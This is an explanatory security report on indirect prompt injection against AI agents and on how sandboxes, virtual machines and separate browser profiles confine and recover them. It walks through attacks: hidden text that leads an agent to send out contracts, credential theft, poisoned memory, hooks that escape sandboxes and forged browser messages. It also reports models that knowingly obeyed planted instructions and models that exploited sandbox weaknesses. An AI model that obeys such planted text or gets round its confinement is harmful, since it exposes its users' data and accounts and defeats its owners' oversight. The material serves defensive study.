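# Isolation and recovery planning for AI agents that read untrusted content

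## How an agent that reads the open web is compromised

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools such as a browser, a shell (a program that runs typed commands) or an email account. People use agents to book travel, compare products, sort mail and write software. Most of these jobs require the agent to read untrusted content, which is any text, image, file or tool output that someone other than the agent's user or operator could have written. An attacker can plant instructions in this content, hoping that an agent will follow them. Security researchers call this attack indirect prompt injection. It is "indirect" because the attacker leaves text where the model will come across it instead of typing it into the model.

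Isolation and recovery planning both assume that some attacks will succeed. Isolating an agent means running it in a confined environment, such as a virtual machine (a software computer with its own operating-system kernel) or a separate browser profile, and giving it its own accounts, so that an attacker who takes control of it gains little. Recovery planning means deciding in advance how to revoke the agent's credentials, rebuild its environment and restore its work. Neither idea began with AI. A Sophos author writing in SC Media, a security trade outlet, recalls that about a decade ago defenders of ordinary networks gave up on stopping all malware and began planning for some to get in.

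### Reading, deciding, acting

Unlike a chatbot, which answers and then waits, a browsing agent repeats a cycle until its task ends. *The Hidden Dangers of Browsing AI Agents* (Mudryi, Chaklosh and Wójcik, 2025) calls this cycle sense-plan-act. Software around the model first captures the current page, either by extracting its underlying structure or by taking a screenshot for a vision model to interpret. It then assembles a prompt from the agent's role, the user's task, a record of earlier steps, the captured page and a list of functions the model may call (open an address, extract content, type into a field, submit a form). The model replies in a fixed format with the function it has chosen. Ordinary program code parses the reply and runs the function, the page changes, and the software captures the new page.

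An agent that reads the open web receives the user's request and the text of a stranger's page in the same prompt. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trace the agent's vulnerability to this mixing, since these applications have no reliable way to keep instructions apart from data. Developers can label the page as untrusted and train the model to give such text less authority. But the label is only more text in the same prompt, and training makes the model less likely to obey planted instructions without ruling it out. In six of the paper's 5,200 test runs, a model identified the planted instruction as an attack and complied anyway.

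An agent is hijacked when it starts to follow instructions planted in a page. The hijack can continue after the agent leaves that page, because the software includes a record of earlier steps in each new prompt. Several clicks later, that record may still contain the attacker's goal.

Khodayari and colleagues classed about 87% of the injections they collected as invisible to human visitors. Most were in places that browsers do not display, such as response headers, comments and metadata, and others used tiny type or text in the background colour. Some agent software increases the risk by converting pages to plain text before passing them to the model, which removes the markup that would have shown a passage was hidden. The models in the study followed more injections in plain text than in any other format.

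### The supplier scenario

Suppose a small manufacturer asks an agent to compare four packaging suppliers and tabulate their prices and delivery times. The agent runs on the office manager's laptop, in her everyday browser profile. It can access the company mailbox, where some of the quotations arrived, and a folder of last year's contracts. The third supplier's site contains a line of white text on a white background. According to this text, comparison tools must verify the buyer's existing terms before the site will show a price, and should send the latest contract to a given email address. The supplier may have put the text there, or a stranger may have left it in a customer review. The agent reads it along with the price list, then calls a function to open the contracts folder.

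What happens next depends on what the attacker asked for and what the agent can reach. Four outcomes are worth distinguishing because they require different repairs.

The simplest compromise is a single bad action, such as sending an email, placing an order or deleting a file. The attacker's influence ends with the session, but the harm may still be large, as with a large order.

In the scenario, the attacker steals the contract, but stealing a password or a session token (a string that shows a website the user has already logged in) would be worse, because the attacker could then use the account without the agent. Some developers try to keep secrets away from the model. Browser Use, an open-source agent, puts placeholder names in the prompt and swaps in the real values just before it carries out a command. This hides the password from the company that runs the model. By itself, it does not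 stop a hijacked model from entering the placeholder into the wrong web form, and in May 2025 Mudryi and colleagues reported a working exploit that extracted credentials from Browser Use.

If the agent has a shell, the planted text could get the attacker's code onto the machine by directing the agent to download a "price calculator" and run it. From then on, the attack no longer depends on the model. The program runs with the office manager's permissions and can read whatever her account can read, including files that nobody connected to the agent.

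The last outcome is altered memory or settings. Many agents keep notes between sessions. Suppose the hidden line also asks the agent to note that the third supplier is pre-approved and that its site should be checked before every order. Nothing goes wrong that day, but next month the agent follows its note back to the hostile page without further action by the attacker. The Sophos author in SC Media likens a poisoned memory entry to a backdoor that loads with every session. Changed settings can have the same effect. Microsoft's guidance on OpenClaw, a runtime for agents that users host themselves, lists new permissions for outside applications, scheduled runs and tools with permanent approval as examples. Persistence is the general term for a change that lets an attacker's influence survive a restart or a new session.

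One attack can produce several of these. Microsoft describes a chain that starts with a malicious "skill", an add-on that an agent or its owner downloads from a public registry. Once installed, the skill reads the agent's tokens and saved instructions. The attacker then uses the tokens through the same interfaces as the agent, so the activity looks like legitimate automation, and finally changes the configuration to keep control. The entry point differs from the supplier's hidden text, but the owner is left with the same damage.

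### Where the damage sits

Microsoft treats the environment in which the agent runs as the new security boundary and divides it into three components.

| Component | What it includes | In the supplier scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The tokens with which the agent uses mail, code repositories, cloud and other services | The mailbox login and every session open in the office manager's browser profile |
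| Execution | The tools that change something: files, shell, infrastructure, messages | Sending mail, editing the folder, running a download |
| Persistence | The ways to keep changes across runs: tasks, configuration, schedules | The agent's saved notes, a mail-forwarding rule, a scheduled job |

The four outcomes map onto these components fairly well. A bad action and attacker code belong to execution, stolen credentials to identity, and altered memory to persistence. The stolen contract is harder to place because the agent used both its identity and its tools to send it, and the copy is now on a computer that the manufacturer has never seen. An owner can cut off an attacker's control at these components but can't use them to recover data that has already left.

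Identity also spreads damage further than the other two. A compromised agent's blast radius is everything it could read, change or send. Here it includes every website where the office manager happened to be logged in, most of which have nothing to do with packaging. A copied token works from any machine. Wiping the laptop removes the attacker's program and the poisoned notes, but the token stays valid until somebody revokes it.

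### Injections on the public web

In April 2026 Google published the results of a search of Common Crawl, a public archive that takes monthly snapshots of two to three billion web pages. Its researchers first looked for well-known phrases such as "if you are an AI". Most hits were harmless because articles about prompt injection quote the same phrases. The researchers therefore had the Gemini model classify the intent of each passage and checked the results by hand.

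Much of the rest was pranks, guidance for AI summaries, attempts to make AI assistants recommend a business, and attempts to keep AI systems away. One site lured AI systems to a page that streams endless text. Google also found a small number of injections aimed at stealing data and a number of sites with commands to delete files on the reader's machine. It judged that most of these were experiments or pranks by individual site owners, and saw no significant use of the theft techniques that security researchers had published in 2025. Across repeated scans, the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gave no absolute counts, so the rise could be a few dozen pages or many thousands.

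In March 2026, Unit 42, the threat-research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published *Fooling AI Agents*, which draws on the company's telemetry. The group catalogued 22 techniques for building and hiding injections and described 12 cases in detail. One page was designed to make an agent send $5,000 to a PayPal account, another to make it buy running shoes, and a third to make it delete a database. A page selling "military glasses" carried 24 injections, all meant to make an AI reviewer approve a fraudulent advertisement. Across the telemetry, the most common aims were to produce irrelevant output (28.6%), to destroy data (14.2%) and to get past AI content moderation (9.5%). Unit 42 did not say how many pages these percentages are based on, and it knew of no confirmed case of an attack like the one on the advertisement reviewer working against a deployed system. Palo Alto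 Networks sells protection against these attacks.

The academic study is the better source for actual prevalence. Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion addresses from the October 2025 crawl for 3,963 phrases, validated the matches, and confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight in a million. Adding results from two services that scan internet-facing machines brought their collection to 15,387 injections. Only 13 were meant to extract data and 157 to run commands. More than half were meant to make the model produce garbage, and thousands of others were defensive, written to stop AI systems from reusing a site's content or to expose bots. These figures probably differ from Unit 42's 14.2% for data destruction because a security company's telemetry is unlikely to resemble a general crawl.

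Eight in a million is a lower bound. The phrase search misses disguised wording, many languages other than English, and text inside images. The crawl misses most pages behind a login, and it would miss any injection that a site serves only to AI agents. An attacker targeting a particular victim has good reason to use these methods, so the crude injections in a public archive may not be representative of the dangerous ones.

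The three studies counted planted text but did not measure how many agents were hijacked or how much money was lost. Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether models comply with such text. Compliance peaked at 8%, for small models on plain text, but the only task was to summarise a page, and they did not test whether the influence would carry over into the actions of an agent with tools. The Sophos author in SC Media concedes that the best-known examples are still research demonstrations. Google forecasts that attacks will become more common and more sophisticated, which seems plausible. Its reasons are that agents are now capable enough to be worth attacking and that attackers are automating their work.

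### Expected loss as a yardstick

With no loss data to go on, defences still need a common measure. A simple one is

expected loss = chance of compromise × (damage done + cost of recovery).

Compromise here means attacker control over any of the agent's instructions, code, stored state or credentials, so every hijack is a compromise. Damage is what the attacker takes, spends or destroys. Recovery is the work of investigating, revoking credentials, rebuilding and restoring, plus the time spent without the agent. A fraudulent payment causes damage but requires little recovery, while a poisoned memory may do little harm for weeks and then require days of searching, because the owner must work out which notes to trust.

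Some invented numbers illustrate how each term affects the expected loss. Suppose the manufacturer's agent encounters 50 hostile pages in a year, each with a 1% chance of hijacking it. The chance of at least one hijack is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%. If a compromise costs £50,000 in damage and £10,000 in recovery, and at most one happens in the year, the expected loss is about £24,000. A better model that halves the chance per page reduces the loss to about £13,000. A confined environment that cuts damage to £5,000 and recovery to £1,000, without changing the chance of a hijack, reduces it to £2,400. This example overstates the benefit of confinement if the contract is the valuable thing and the agent needs it to do its job, because a virtual machine around the agent would protect other assets but not the contract.

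Model training and filters lower the chance of compromise. Human approval mostly limits damage, because the agent has already been hijacked when it asks and the person blocks the harmful step. Rules on what the agent may do and where it may send data also limit damage, and some stricter designs lower the chance of compromise too by keeping untrusted text away from the part of the system that plans. Isolation and dedicated accounts limit damage and also reduce the work of recovery, because there is less to inspect and the owner can discard the whole environment. Recovery planning mainly reduces the work of recovery, but it also limits damage somewhat, since a stolen token is useful only until someone revokes it.

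The case for limiting damage and planning recovery rests on the chance of compromise never reaching zero. Adam Gavish of Google's GenAI security team writes in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (2026) that indirect prompt injection is not a problem one solves and moves on from. Microsoft advises owners to assume that an agent that browses and installs extensions will eventually process malicious input, and its operating rules for OpenClaw put containment and recoverability ahead of relying on prevention.

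The formula's terms depend on one another. Google notes that attackers weigh costs against benefits, so an agent with little to steal may attract fewer serious attempts. But an owner who trusts the confinement may send the agent to more dangerous sites. The formula also gives an average, which is a poor guide for a firm that a single large loss would bankrupt. For such a firm, a hard limit on what the agent can reach may be worth more than the formula implies.

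## How virtual machines and lighter sandboxes confine an agent

A sandbox restricts what the programs inside it can read, change or contact. The damage a hijacked agent can do depends on how hard the sandbox's boundary is to break and on what the owner has put inside.

To open a file or a network connection, a program must send a request (a system call) to the kernel, the core of the operating system, which either carries it out or refuses. Normally the kernel applies the permissions of the person who started the program. A sandbox adds a stricter check between the agent's code and the machine.

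This check has to happen outside the agent's own software. According to NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, agent software can inspect a command before running it, but if that command starts a second program, the agent software cannot see or control what that program does. Lists of forbidden commands often fail for similar reasons. One of the 39 papers surveyed in Rashidi's *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) tested 1,709 such lists from GitHub. Between 69% and 98.6% of them could be bypassed, depending on the kind of bypass.

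A Python "virtual environment" gives a project its own set of software packages so that versions don't clash. Code in it still runs with all of the user's permissions, so it is not a sandbox.

### The ladder of isolation

The main ways to confine an agent differ in how much of the host (the real machine) they share with it. Some rely on the host's kernel to enforce restrictions. A virtual machine has its own kernel. A hypervisor, the program that divides real hardware among virtual machines, separates it from the host.

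| Boundary | Shared with the host | What an attacker inside must defeat | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating-system sandbox | Kernel, installed programs, and any files the rules don't exclude | The rules or the kernel | Starts almost at once and keeps the user's normal tools, but someone must write the rules |
| Container | Kernel | The container software or the kernel | Starts quickly, but needs a packaged image of the agent's tools |
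| Container with a user-space kernel | Kernel, reached only through a substitute | The substitute kernel, then the real one | Slower system calls, and some programs fail to run |
| MicroVM | Hardware and hypervisor | The hypervisor or one of a few virtual devices | A fraction of a second at best, more memory, usually no desktop |
| Full VM | Hardware, hypervisor and many virtual devices | The hypervisor or any of those devices | A full boot, gigabytes of memory and disk, a second system to update |
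| Separate computer | Only the network, accounts and files that the owner connects | Another machine, over the network | Hardware or rent, and the trouble of moving files |

Seatbelt, the macOS sandbox, attaches rules to a process, and the kernel applies them to that process and everything it starts. On Linux, bubblewrap uses kernel features called namespaces to give a process a restricted view of the machine. Linux containers use the same features, so moving from bubblewrap to an ordinary container mainly adds convenient packaging rather than stronger isolation.

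Both leave the host's kernel exposed to whatever code the agent runs. NVIDIA considers this a serious gap because agents routinely write and run arbitrary code, which lets an attacker target kernel flaws directly. The software that starts containers can have flaws too. Rashidi cites "Leaky Vessels", a 2024 bug, since patched, in the widely used container program runc. Runc left open a reference to a directory on the host, which a specially built container could use to reach the host's files.

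gVisor puts a substitute kernel in between. It runs as an ordinary program, receives the container's system calls and handles them itself, making only a limited set of calls to the real kernel. NVIDIA prefers it to a fully shared kernel but says its guarantees may be weaker than those of full virtualization.

An attacker who takes over the guest kernel in a virtual machine must still get past the hypervisor to escape. A microVM uses the same kind of boundary as a full VM but has fewer virtual devices. Any of these devices could contain a flaw, so a microVM may be harder to escape than the full VM below it in the table. The full VM has the advantage of being able to run a normal desktop and browser. MicroVMs also start quickly. *Microsoft eXecution Container (MXC)*, a developer's public notes on Microsoft's sandboxing software, cites documentation that claims a startup time of about 100 milliseconds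 and memory use of about 100 MB for one experimental version. NVIDIA points out that virtualization overhead is often modest compared with the time an agent spends waiting for its language model.

An agent on a separate computer doesn't share hardware with the user's own machine. The separate computer can be an old laptop or a rented machine in a data centre, such as Microsoft's Windows 365 for Agents. A rented machine is usually a virtual machine itself, but its host doesn't hold the user's own files. An old laptop on the office Wi-Fi may still be able to reach the printer and the shared drive.

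Capable models have found and used weaknesses in sandboxes, so a boundary has to withstand the agent's own attempts to get past it as well as an attacker's code.

The ladder ranks only one kind of protection. *The AI escape is a red herring*, a TechRadar opinion piece by the chief executive of the software vendor Coder, describes a community scheme that scores a sandbox from 0 to 4 on each of seven layers, including files, network and credentials. A score of 1 means that a program can ignore the restriction, 2 means that software outside the program enforces it but an operator could change it, and 3 means that the kernel enforces it irreversibly. A score of 4 means that the protected thing doesn't exist inside the sandbox. An agent in a microVM could score 4 for isolation from the host but 1 for its network, if only a setting that programs can ignore directed its traffic through a filter.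 Geiger (2026), in *Layered sandboxing for AI agents*, similarly argues that no single sandbox technology covers the whole threat. Geiger's article appears on the site of Red Hat, which sells one of the two layers the article recommends combining.

### Anthropic's three designs

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses three of these boundaries in its products. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes how each had developed by 2026, including what went wrong.

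The chat service claude.ai can write and run code in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers. Nothing runs on the user's computer, so a hijacked session cannot damage it. However, the agent cannot access the user's own files, and the container's files last for only one session. An escape from the container would mainly threaten Anthropic and its other customers, so most of the security work before launch was conventional, such as configuring networks and authenticating internal services.

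Claude Code, a programming agent, runs on the developer's machine and needs access to that machine's files and shell. At first it could read freely but had to ask permission before writing, running a command or using the network. Users soon stopped paying attention to the requests. Anthropic then added an operating-system sandbox, built on Seatbelt for macOS and bubblewrap for Linux, which made most of the requests unnecessary. The sandboxed agent can read files, write only within the project folder, and make no network connections by default.

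Letting an agent read widely across the disk is convenient for programmers, whose tools keep settings in many places, but some of those files hold passwords and access keys. Keeping those secrets on the machine then depends mostly on the network rule. Claude Code has another weakness, which Anthropic acknowledges. A privileged process outside the sandbox decides whether to sandbox each command, so a persuasive injection or a careless click can lead it to run a command without the sandbox.

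Claude Cowork is for general office work, and Anthropic reasoned that its users could not be expected to judge shell commands, so it wanted a boundary that didn't depend on their judgement. The first version ran entirely inside a full VM, using Apple's virtualization software on Macs and Microsoft's on Windows. The VM has its own Linux kernel, file system and list of processes. On the host, it can access only a workspace folder that the user selects and a settings folder named .claude. The user's passwords stay in the host's keychain. Two of the VM's six main isolation mechanisms operate outside the guest's kernel and would still work if an attacker gained full administrative control inside the VM.

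Suppose the office manager had used this design and selected a folder containing only her blank comparison table. The planted text could still have hijacked the agent, but the instruction to open last year's contracts would have failed because the VM had no access to them. If she had selected her whole Documents folder to save time, the VM would not have protected the contracts.

#### Mounted folders

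Mounting a host folder makes it available inside a VM. Cowork offers three modes for this: read-only, read-write, and read-write without deletion. Read-only access stops the agent from altering files but not from copying them. The no-delete mode protects against a command that empties the folder but, judging by its name, would still let an agent overwrite a file with rubbish. Anthropic lets companies' administrators limit which folders employees may mount.

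A symbolic link, which is a file that points to another location, can bypass software that checks folder paths. If the software approves a path before following the link, a link inside the permitted folder can lead to a file outside it. Anthropic advises following every link first and then checking where it leads.

#### Why the agent loop left the VM

The agent loop is the program that sends each prompt to the model, reads the reply and calls the tools. In Cowork's first version, it ran inside the VM with everything else. No process outside the VM could grant an exception, so neither an injection nor a tired user could lead to one. But whenever the VM failed to start, Cowork stopped working and could not help the user find the fault.

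Anthropic therefore moved the loop to the host and kept code execution inside the VM. It considers the effect on security minimal because the VM still controls the files and network that the agent's code can use. That seems right for code, but it is less clear for the loop, which processes text from untrusted pages. The loop now runs on the user's real machine, where a flaw in it would have worse consequences than inside the VM.

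Anthropic also moved local MCP servers out of the VM. These small programs on the user's computer connect the model to other software through the Model Context Protocol standard. Inside the VM, they were hard to audit and tended to break when the VM was updated, and some needed a database or another program on the host. Anthropic now treats them like any other software a user installs and lets administrators decide which ones to allow. A hijacked agent that calls one acts outside the VM, with whatever access that server has.

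### Gemini's microVMs and Windows execution containers

According to Google's *How Gemini's defense-in-depth approach works*, from November 2026, the Gemini assistant browses websites and runs code by default in Agent Compute Engine, a service in Google's cloud that gives agents hardware-isolated microVMs. A user who asks Gemini to investigate a high electricity bill doesn't have to install a VM, and any malicious page it visits opens on Google's machine instead of her laptop.

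Google acknowledges that the agent still has to read untrusted content inside the sandbox, so it adds filters, link rules and confirmation requests. The sandbox also doesn't isolate the agent from accounts that the user opens for it. When Gemini reaches a login page, it hands the remote browser to the user, who signs in and hands it back. The microVM then contains a live session with the electricity company. Google offers a setting to clear saved remote logins, which implies that some logins outlast the task.

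Microsoft has taken a different approach for Windows, where agents run on the user's own computer. *Windows platform security for AI agents* (June 2026) introduced an early preview of Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC), a layer on top of existing sandboxes. A developer lists the files and network destinations that an agent needs, and MXC translates the list into rules for the sandbox the developer has chosen. The agent cannot edit the list. In Microsoft's example, an agent that updates a website may read the production server's configuration but not change it, even if the agent concludes that changing it would be the fastest way to finish.

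MXC became generally available on 7 October 2026. Clubic's *Microsoft veut empêcher les agents IA de faire n'importe quoi* lists four kinds of container:

- Process containers are the lightest. ilSoftware.it's *Windows 11 mette gli agenti AI in sandbox* explains that they use AppContainer on Windows, Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux.
- Session containers, for Windows only, give the agent its own Windows account, desktop and clipboard.
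- WSL containers run Linux tools through the Windows Subsystem for Linux.
- MicroVMs provide the strongest separation and are still experimental.

How far to trust MXC is debatable. During the preview, its documentation stated that "no MXC profiles should be treated as security boundaries currently," according to the security-research site Origin. Microsoft removed this warning on 6 October, a day before the stable release, without changing any of the underlying sandboxes, according to the developer's notes on MXC. The developer still recommends treating MXC as protection against accidents, not against a determined attacker. On macOS, MXC cannot restrict traffic by website name without a separate proxy (a program through which all traffic passes).

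Some management tools are also missing. Exame's *Microsoft traz novas ferramentas de IA para o Windows* (2026) reports that Microsoft has postponed the identity controls that would distinguish an agent's activity from an employee's and the policies that would let a company manage MXC centrally. Windows 365 for Agents is the more mature option for a company that wants a strong boundary now. Microsoft made it generally available by June, and it confines a compromise to a disposable cloud PC.

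### Where confinement fails

Anthropic reports that the hypervisors, gVisor and the kernel's system-call filter all held up across its products, and that the failures were in the parts it had built around them. This is one company's experience, but it fits the other evidence, in which attackers mostly bypass a boundary instead of breaking through it.

A shared folder is the most common way around a VM's isolation. Any file the agent writes there is also on the host, where the user or another program may open it. Without exploiting any flaw in the VM, a hijacked agent could leave a spreadsheet with a malicious macro in the supplier folder, and the macro would run on the office manager's laptop when she opened the file.

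Configuration files cause a similar problem, but nobody has to open them. Many agents support hooks, commands that run automatically on events such as the start of a session. NVIDIA warns that hooks and the commands that start MCP servers often run outside the sandbox. An agent that can edit its own configuration can therefore write a command inside the sandbox and have it run outside later. If the file belongs to a shared code project, the command can reach everyone who copies the project.

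Claude Code had a version of this flaw. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outside researchers reported three vulnerabilities in which code ran before the user had agreed to anything. In the simplest case, a developer downloaded a project to review, and it contained a settings file with a hook. When Claude Code started, it read the settings and ran the hook before asking whether the user trusted the folder. Rashidi describes a related flaw that could send a user's Anthropic access keys to an attacker before Claude Code asked that question. Anthropic fixed the three vulnerabilities by making Claude Code wait for the user's answer before reading the project's settings.

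Home-made network filters are another weak point. Anthropic's filter for Cowork checked only the destination of traffic, so it let files out to an attacker's account on Anthropic's own service. Established filters have been attacked and repaired for years, so an owner who needs one would do better to configure an existing filter than to write a new one.

Misconfiguration is harder to fix by choosing better software. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, evaluated OpenClaw and three similar agents, including one built mainly for security and one that wraps an existing agent in a protected runtime. Several protections failed in practice even against attackers with modest abilities, and operating the agents safely required detailed knowledge of the system. All four agents checked file access with the same privileges they used to process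 input, so an attacker who took over the input handling would be well placed to defeat the check too.

Owners also loosen rules to get work done. Rashidi's survey includes a review of 290 public reports of misuse across 13 agent frameworks, which found that users often had to choose between giving an agent unrestricted access to files and constantly approving its actions. Many will choose unrestricted access. MXC's learning mode is intended to help with this. It blocks forbidden operations and records them, which shows the developer what the agent needed. A permissive mode records the same operations but allows them, so it is risky to leave on once the agent starts reading untrusted pages. Rashidi notes that every enforcement mechanism in the survey assumes that whoever writes the rules is honest, and that none of the papers deals with mistakes in writing them.

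#### The monitoring blind spot

Many companies install endpoint detection and response (EDR) software on their computers. It records which programs start, which files they access and which addresses they contact, and alerts the security team to suspicious activity. When companies evaluated Cowork, their security teams asked why EDR could not monitor activity inside its VM. The VM appears to the host as a single process, and the isolation that confines the agent also blocks monitoring from outside.

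Running an agent in a VM can leave a company less informed about a compromise than running it unconfined. A downloaded "price calculator" that searched the laptop for passwords might trigger an alert, while the same program in a VM could run unnoticed for as long as the VM exists. It would find less there, but the owner might not learn of the compromise, and recovery can't begin until somebody does. To address this, Anthropic lets administrators export event logs afterwards, which it concedes is not the same as live monitoring.

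This blind spot is avoidable. IT-Administrator's *Microsoft gibt WSL Containers für Windows frei* reports that an extension to Microsoft's EDR product can now record processes, files and network activity inside WSL containers and link them to the host Windows machine. *WSL containers are generally available on Windows* (Pogorelec, 2026) adds that administrators can disable these containers or restrict where their images come from. For other VMs, a company can install monitoring software in the guest, but an attacker with full control of the guest could tamper with it. Records kept outside the guest, such as those of a network proxy, are therefore more reliable, even if they contain less detail.

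### NVIDIA's controls as a check

NVIDIA's security testers consider three controls mandatory and recommend six others. The comparison below checks Anthropic's two designs for users' own computers against these controls, based on Anthropic's descriptions.

| NVIDIA's control | Claude Code sandbox | Cowork VM |
|---|---|---|
| **Required:** block network access except to known-good sites | Yes, no network by default | Yes, a list of permitted sites |
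| **Required:** block writes outside the workspace | Yes | Yes, apart from the .claude folder |
| **Required:** block the agent from changing any configuration file | Not described | Not described, and the VM can see the .claude folder |
| Block reads outside the workspace | No | Yes, with the same exception |
| Sandbox the whole application, including hooks and MCP servers | No | No, the loop and local MCP servers run on the host |
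| Use a kernel separate from the host's | No | Yes |
| Ask for fresh approval for every exception | Not described | The design aims to avoid exceptions |
| Supply only the secrets that the task needs | No, the agent can read stored keys | Yes, the VM receives a limited token for each session |
| Destroy and recreate the sandbox regularly | Not described | Not described |

The VM confines an agent better than the lighter sandbox does, mostly because it hides files and passwords that the sandbox leaves readable. Neither design confines the whole application. NVIDIA says the agent should never be able to change configuration files, even with the user's approval, and that only the user should edit them, by hand. It is almost as strict about exceptions, because if a user once allows an agent to edit a file that runs when a shell starts, and the software remembers the answer, a later injection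 can use the same permission to plant code.

NVIDIA suggests four tiers of access for everyday use. First, the company blocks access to its most sensitive files, and users cannot override the block. Second, the agent may read and write freely in its workspace, except for configuration files. Third, it may perform a few specific operations outside the workspace that its work requires. Fourth, anything else needs approval each time.

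NVIDIA wrote this advice for programming agents, which can do much of their work with access to a handful of sites. An agent that compares suppliers on the open web has to visit sites that nobody has approved in advance, so it cannot fully meet the first required control. Asking the office manager to approve each new site wouldn't help much, since she can't tell which one contains the hidden text. She can, however, control what the agent has access to while it browses. A sandbox with open web access is reasonably safe if it contains a blank table and no passwords, but much less safe if its browser is logged in to the company mailbox.

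## Separate browser profiles and dedicated accounts

A hijacked browser agent can do serious damage without installing malware, because the browser is already logged in to the user's accounts. When the office manager signs in to her mailbox, the site stores a session token in a cookie, a small piece of data that her browser sends back with every later request. An agent working in her everyday browser profile (the browser's store of cookies, saved passwords, history and extensions) sends the same cookies, so every site where she is logged in treats the agent as her.

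### Why the same-origin policy doesn't stop an agent

Browsers have always had to show hostile pages alongside private ones, so they enforce the same-origin policy, which stops a script from one origin (roughly, one website) from reading another's data. For example, a script on the third supplier's site can't read the mailbox open in the next tab. Chrome adds site isolation, which runs each website in a separate process called a renderer. A page that takes over its renderer should still not be able to reach other sites' data.

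Agents cross these boundaries in normal use. *Site Isolation is Dead*, by Lee, Keum and colleagues, describes a user who asks BrowserOS, an open-source browser with a built-in agent, to summarise a news article in one tab and email the summary from Gmail in another. The agent reads the article, sends the text to its model and types the result into Gmail. Because the data travels through the model's prompt, no script on either page reads the other page, and the policy has nothing to block.

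### The Trail of Bits analysis

The security firm Trail of Bits tested several agentic browsers and published its results in January 2026. *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* divides the system into four trust zones. The chat context holds the agent's loop, conversation history and local state. Third-party servers belong mainly to the company that runs the model. Browsing origins are the individual websites that hold the user's private data, and the external network is the rest of the internet, including the attacker's pages. Each of the agent's tools moves data between zones, and the firm sorts the dangerous movements into four classes.

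| Class | What moves | What the firm demonstrated |
|---|---|---|
| INJECTION | Untrusted text enters the chat context | A planted document made the agent claim that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the Moon |
| CTX_IN | Private data from a website enters the chat context | The agent fetched a name from a service where the user was logged in |
| REV_CTX_IN | Data from the chat context changes the user's state on a website or in the browser | The agent opened a login link and silently signed the user in to the attacker's account |
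| CTX_OUT | Data from the chat context leaves in a request | The agent opened an address that contained the user's name |

The worst attacks combine several classes. In one test, the user asked the agent to summarise a page, and the page redefined "summarise" as carrying out the attacker's instructions. The agent loaded another service using the user's cookies, read the name in its welcome message and put that name in a made-up subdomain of Wikipedia, which the browser's rules allowed. Looking up the address sent the name across the network, where an eavesdropper could read it if the lookup was unencrypted. Trail of Bits compares this to cross-site request forgery, an older attack in which a hostile page makes the browser send requests with the user's cookies.

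Another test involved only one website, Instagram. The attacker sent the victim a direct message, and when the victim asked for a summary of recent messages, the agent collected contact names or snippets of conversation and sent them out. Any site that displays other people's writing, including a mailbox, is open to this attack.

The firm did not name the products because their makers declined to coordinate on disclosure, so readers can't tell which browsers were affected or whether anyone has fixed them. Its main short-term recommendation is to remove the access that made the theft possible by running the agent's tools in a separate browser that doesn't authenticate as the user. This blocks CTX_IN and REV_CTX_IN for the user's own accounts, but a page can still mislead the agent, and whatever is already in the conversation can still leak.

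A separate profile is less convenient because an agent without the user's cookies can't check her orders or read her mail unless she signs in again in the agent's browser. Trail of Bits also proposes a longer-term rule limiting which sites an agent may contact after reading others, so that it could keep some of its access.

### What a separate profile divides

According to the *User Data Directory* documentation for Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, each browser profile is a subfolder of one "user data directory" inside the user's account on the computer. On Windows, Alice's first profile is normally a folder called Default under C:\Users\Alice. A second profile gets its own folder next to it, with its own cookies, saved passwords, history, bookmarks and extensions.

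Synchronisation can undo part of this separation. Chrome can share history between devices signed in to the same browser account, and an extension with the right permission can read all of it. If the office manager signs the agent's new profile in to her own Google account and turns on synchronisation, some of the data she meant to keep out of that profile may be copied into it. The new profile should have no browser account, or one that belongs to the agent.

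A browser profile that contains only the agent's extension also keeps other extensions from triggering the agent's tasks. Travis Media's *Claude for Chrome*, a personal blog post, relays reports of a flaw that let another extension in the same browser do this to Anthropic's Claude extension. The flaw reportedly remained unpatched as of mid-July 2026, although forged tasks still required confirmation if the user had left approvals on.

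A separate profile does not protect files. Both profiles belong to the same operating-system user, so an agent that also has a shell can read the documents folder and probably the everyday profile's folder. The agent's downloads are saved under the same user account, where the office manager might open them.

A new profile also doesn't fix flaws in the browser itself. Lee and colleagues examined two open-source agentic browsers and seven Chrome extensions and found that all nine were vulnerable to an attacker who controlled the renderer showing a hostile page. In their main attack, the renderer sends a forged message to the agent's privileged background process, which accepts it as the user's request. Training a model to distrust web pages would not help much, because the instruction doesn't arrive as page text. In one demonstration, the attacker retrieved a victim's paper from a conference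 website and sent phishing emails in the victim's name. In a second attack, the attacker read the agent's stored conversation histories and access keys.

These attacks need a working browser exploit, which is harder to produce than hidden text. But Lee and colleagues counted 295 published Chrome vulnerabilities between January 2023 and December 2025, and on average at least one every two months let an attacker run code in a renderer. Trail of Bits found that many agentic browsers run versions of Chromium weeks or months behind on security patches. The nine products don't include the main agents from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so the result may not apply to them. With a separate profile, a forged request could use only the logins in that profile.

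### Stronger separations than a profile

Stronger arrangements divide more of the system.

| Arrangement | What it separates | What remains shared |
|---|---|---|
| Automation context | Cookies and site storage | The running browser and the connection that controls it |
| Separate profile | Also saved passwords, history and extensions | The browser program, files and operating-system account |
| Separate data directory and browser process | Also the running browser and the key that encrypts its data | Files and operating-system account |
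| Separate operating-system user | Also personal files, if their permissions are set correctly | The kernel, the hardware and the office network |
| Remote browser | Also the user's computer | Any account the user opens in it, and trust in the company that runs it |

Developers who build their own agents can use automation contexts to keep several sets of cookies in one browser, but these contexts "weren't designed as a security boundary", according to natorion, a developer who worked on Chrome's DevTools for agents. The team added storage-separated contexts for testing tasks such as a chat between two logged-in users. Software usually controls Chrome through the Chrome DevTools Protocol (CDP), and any CDP program connected to the browser can attach to pages in every context. Such a program can list tabs, take screenshots, inject scripts and query storage. SpecterOps' *Return of the Cookie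 Monster* (2026) says it can generally do whatever the user could do. For shared environments, natorion recommends separate data directories with separate Chrome processes.

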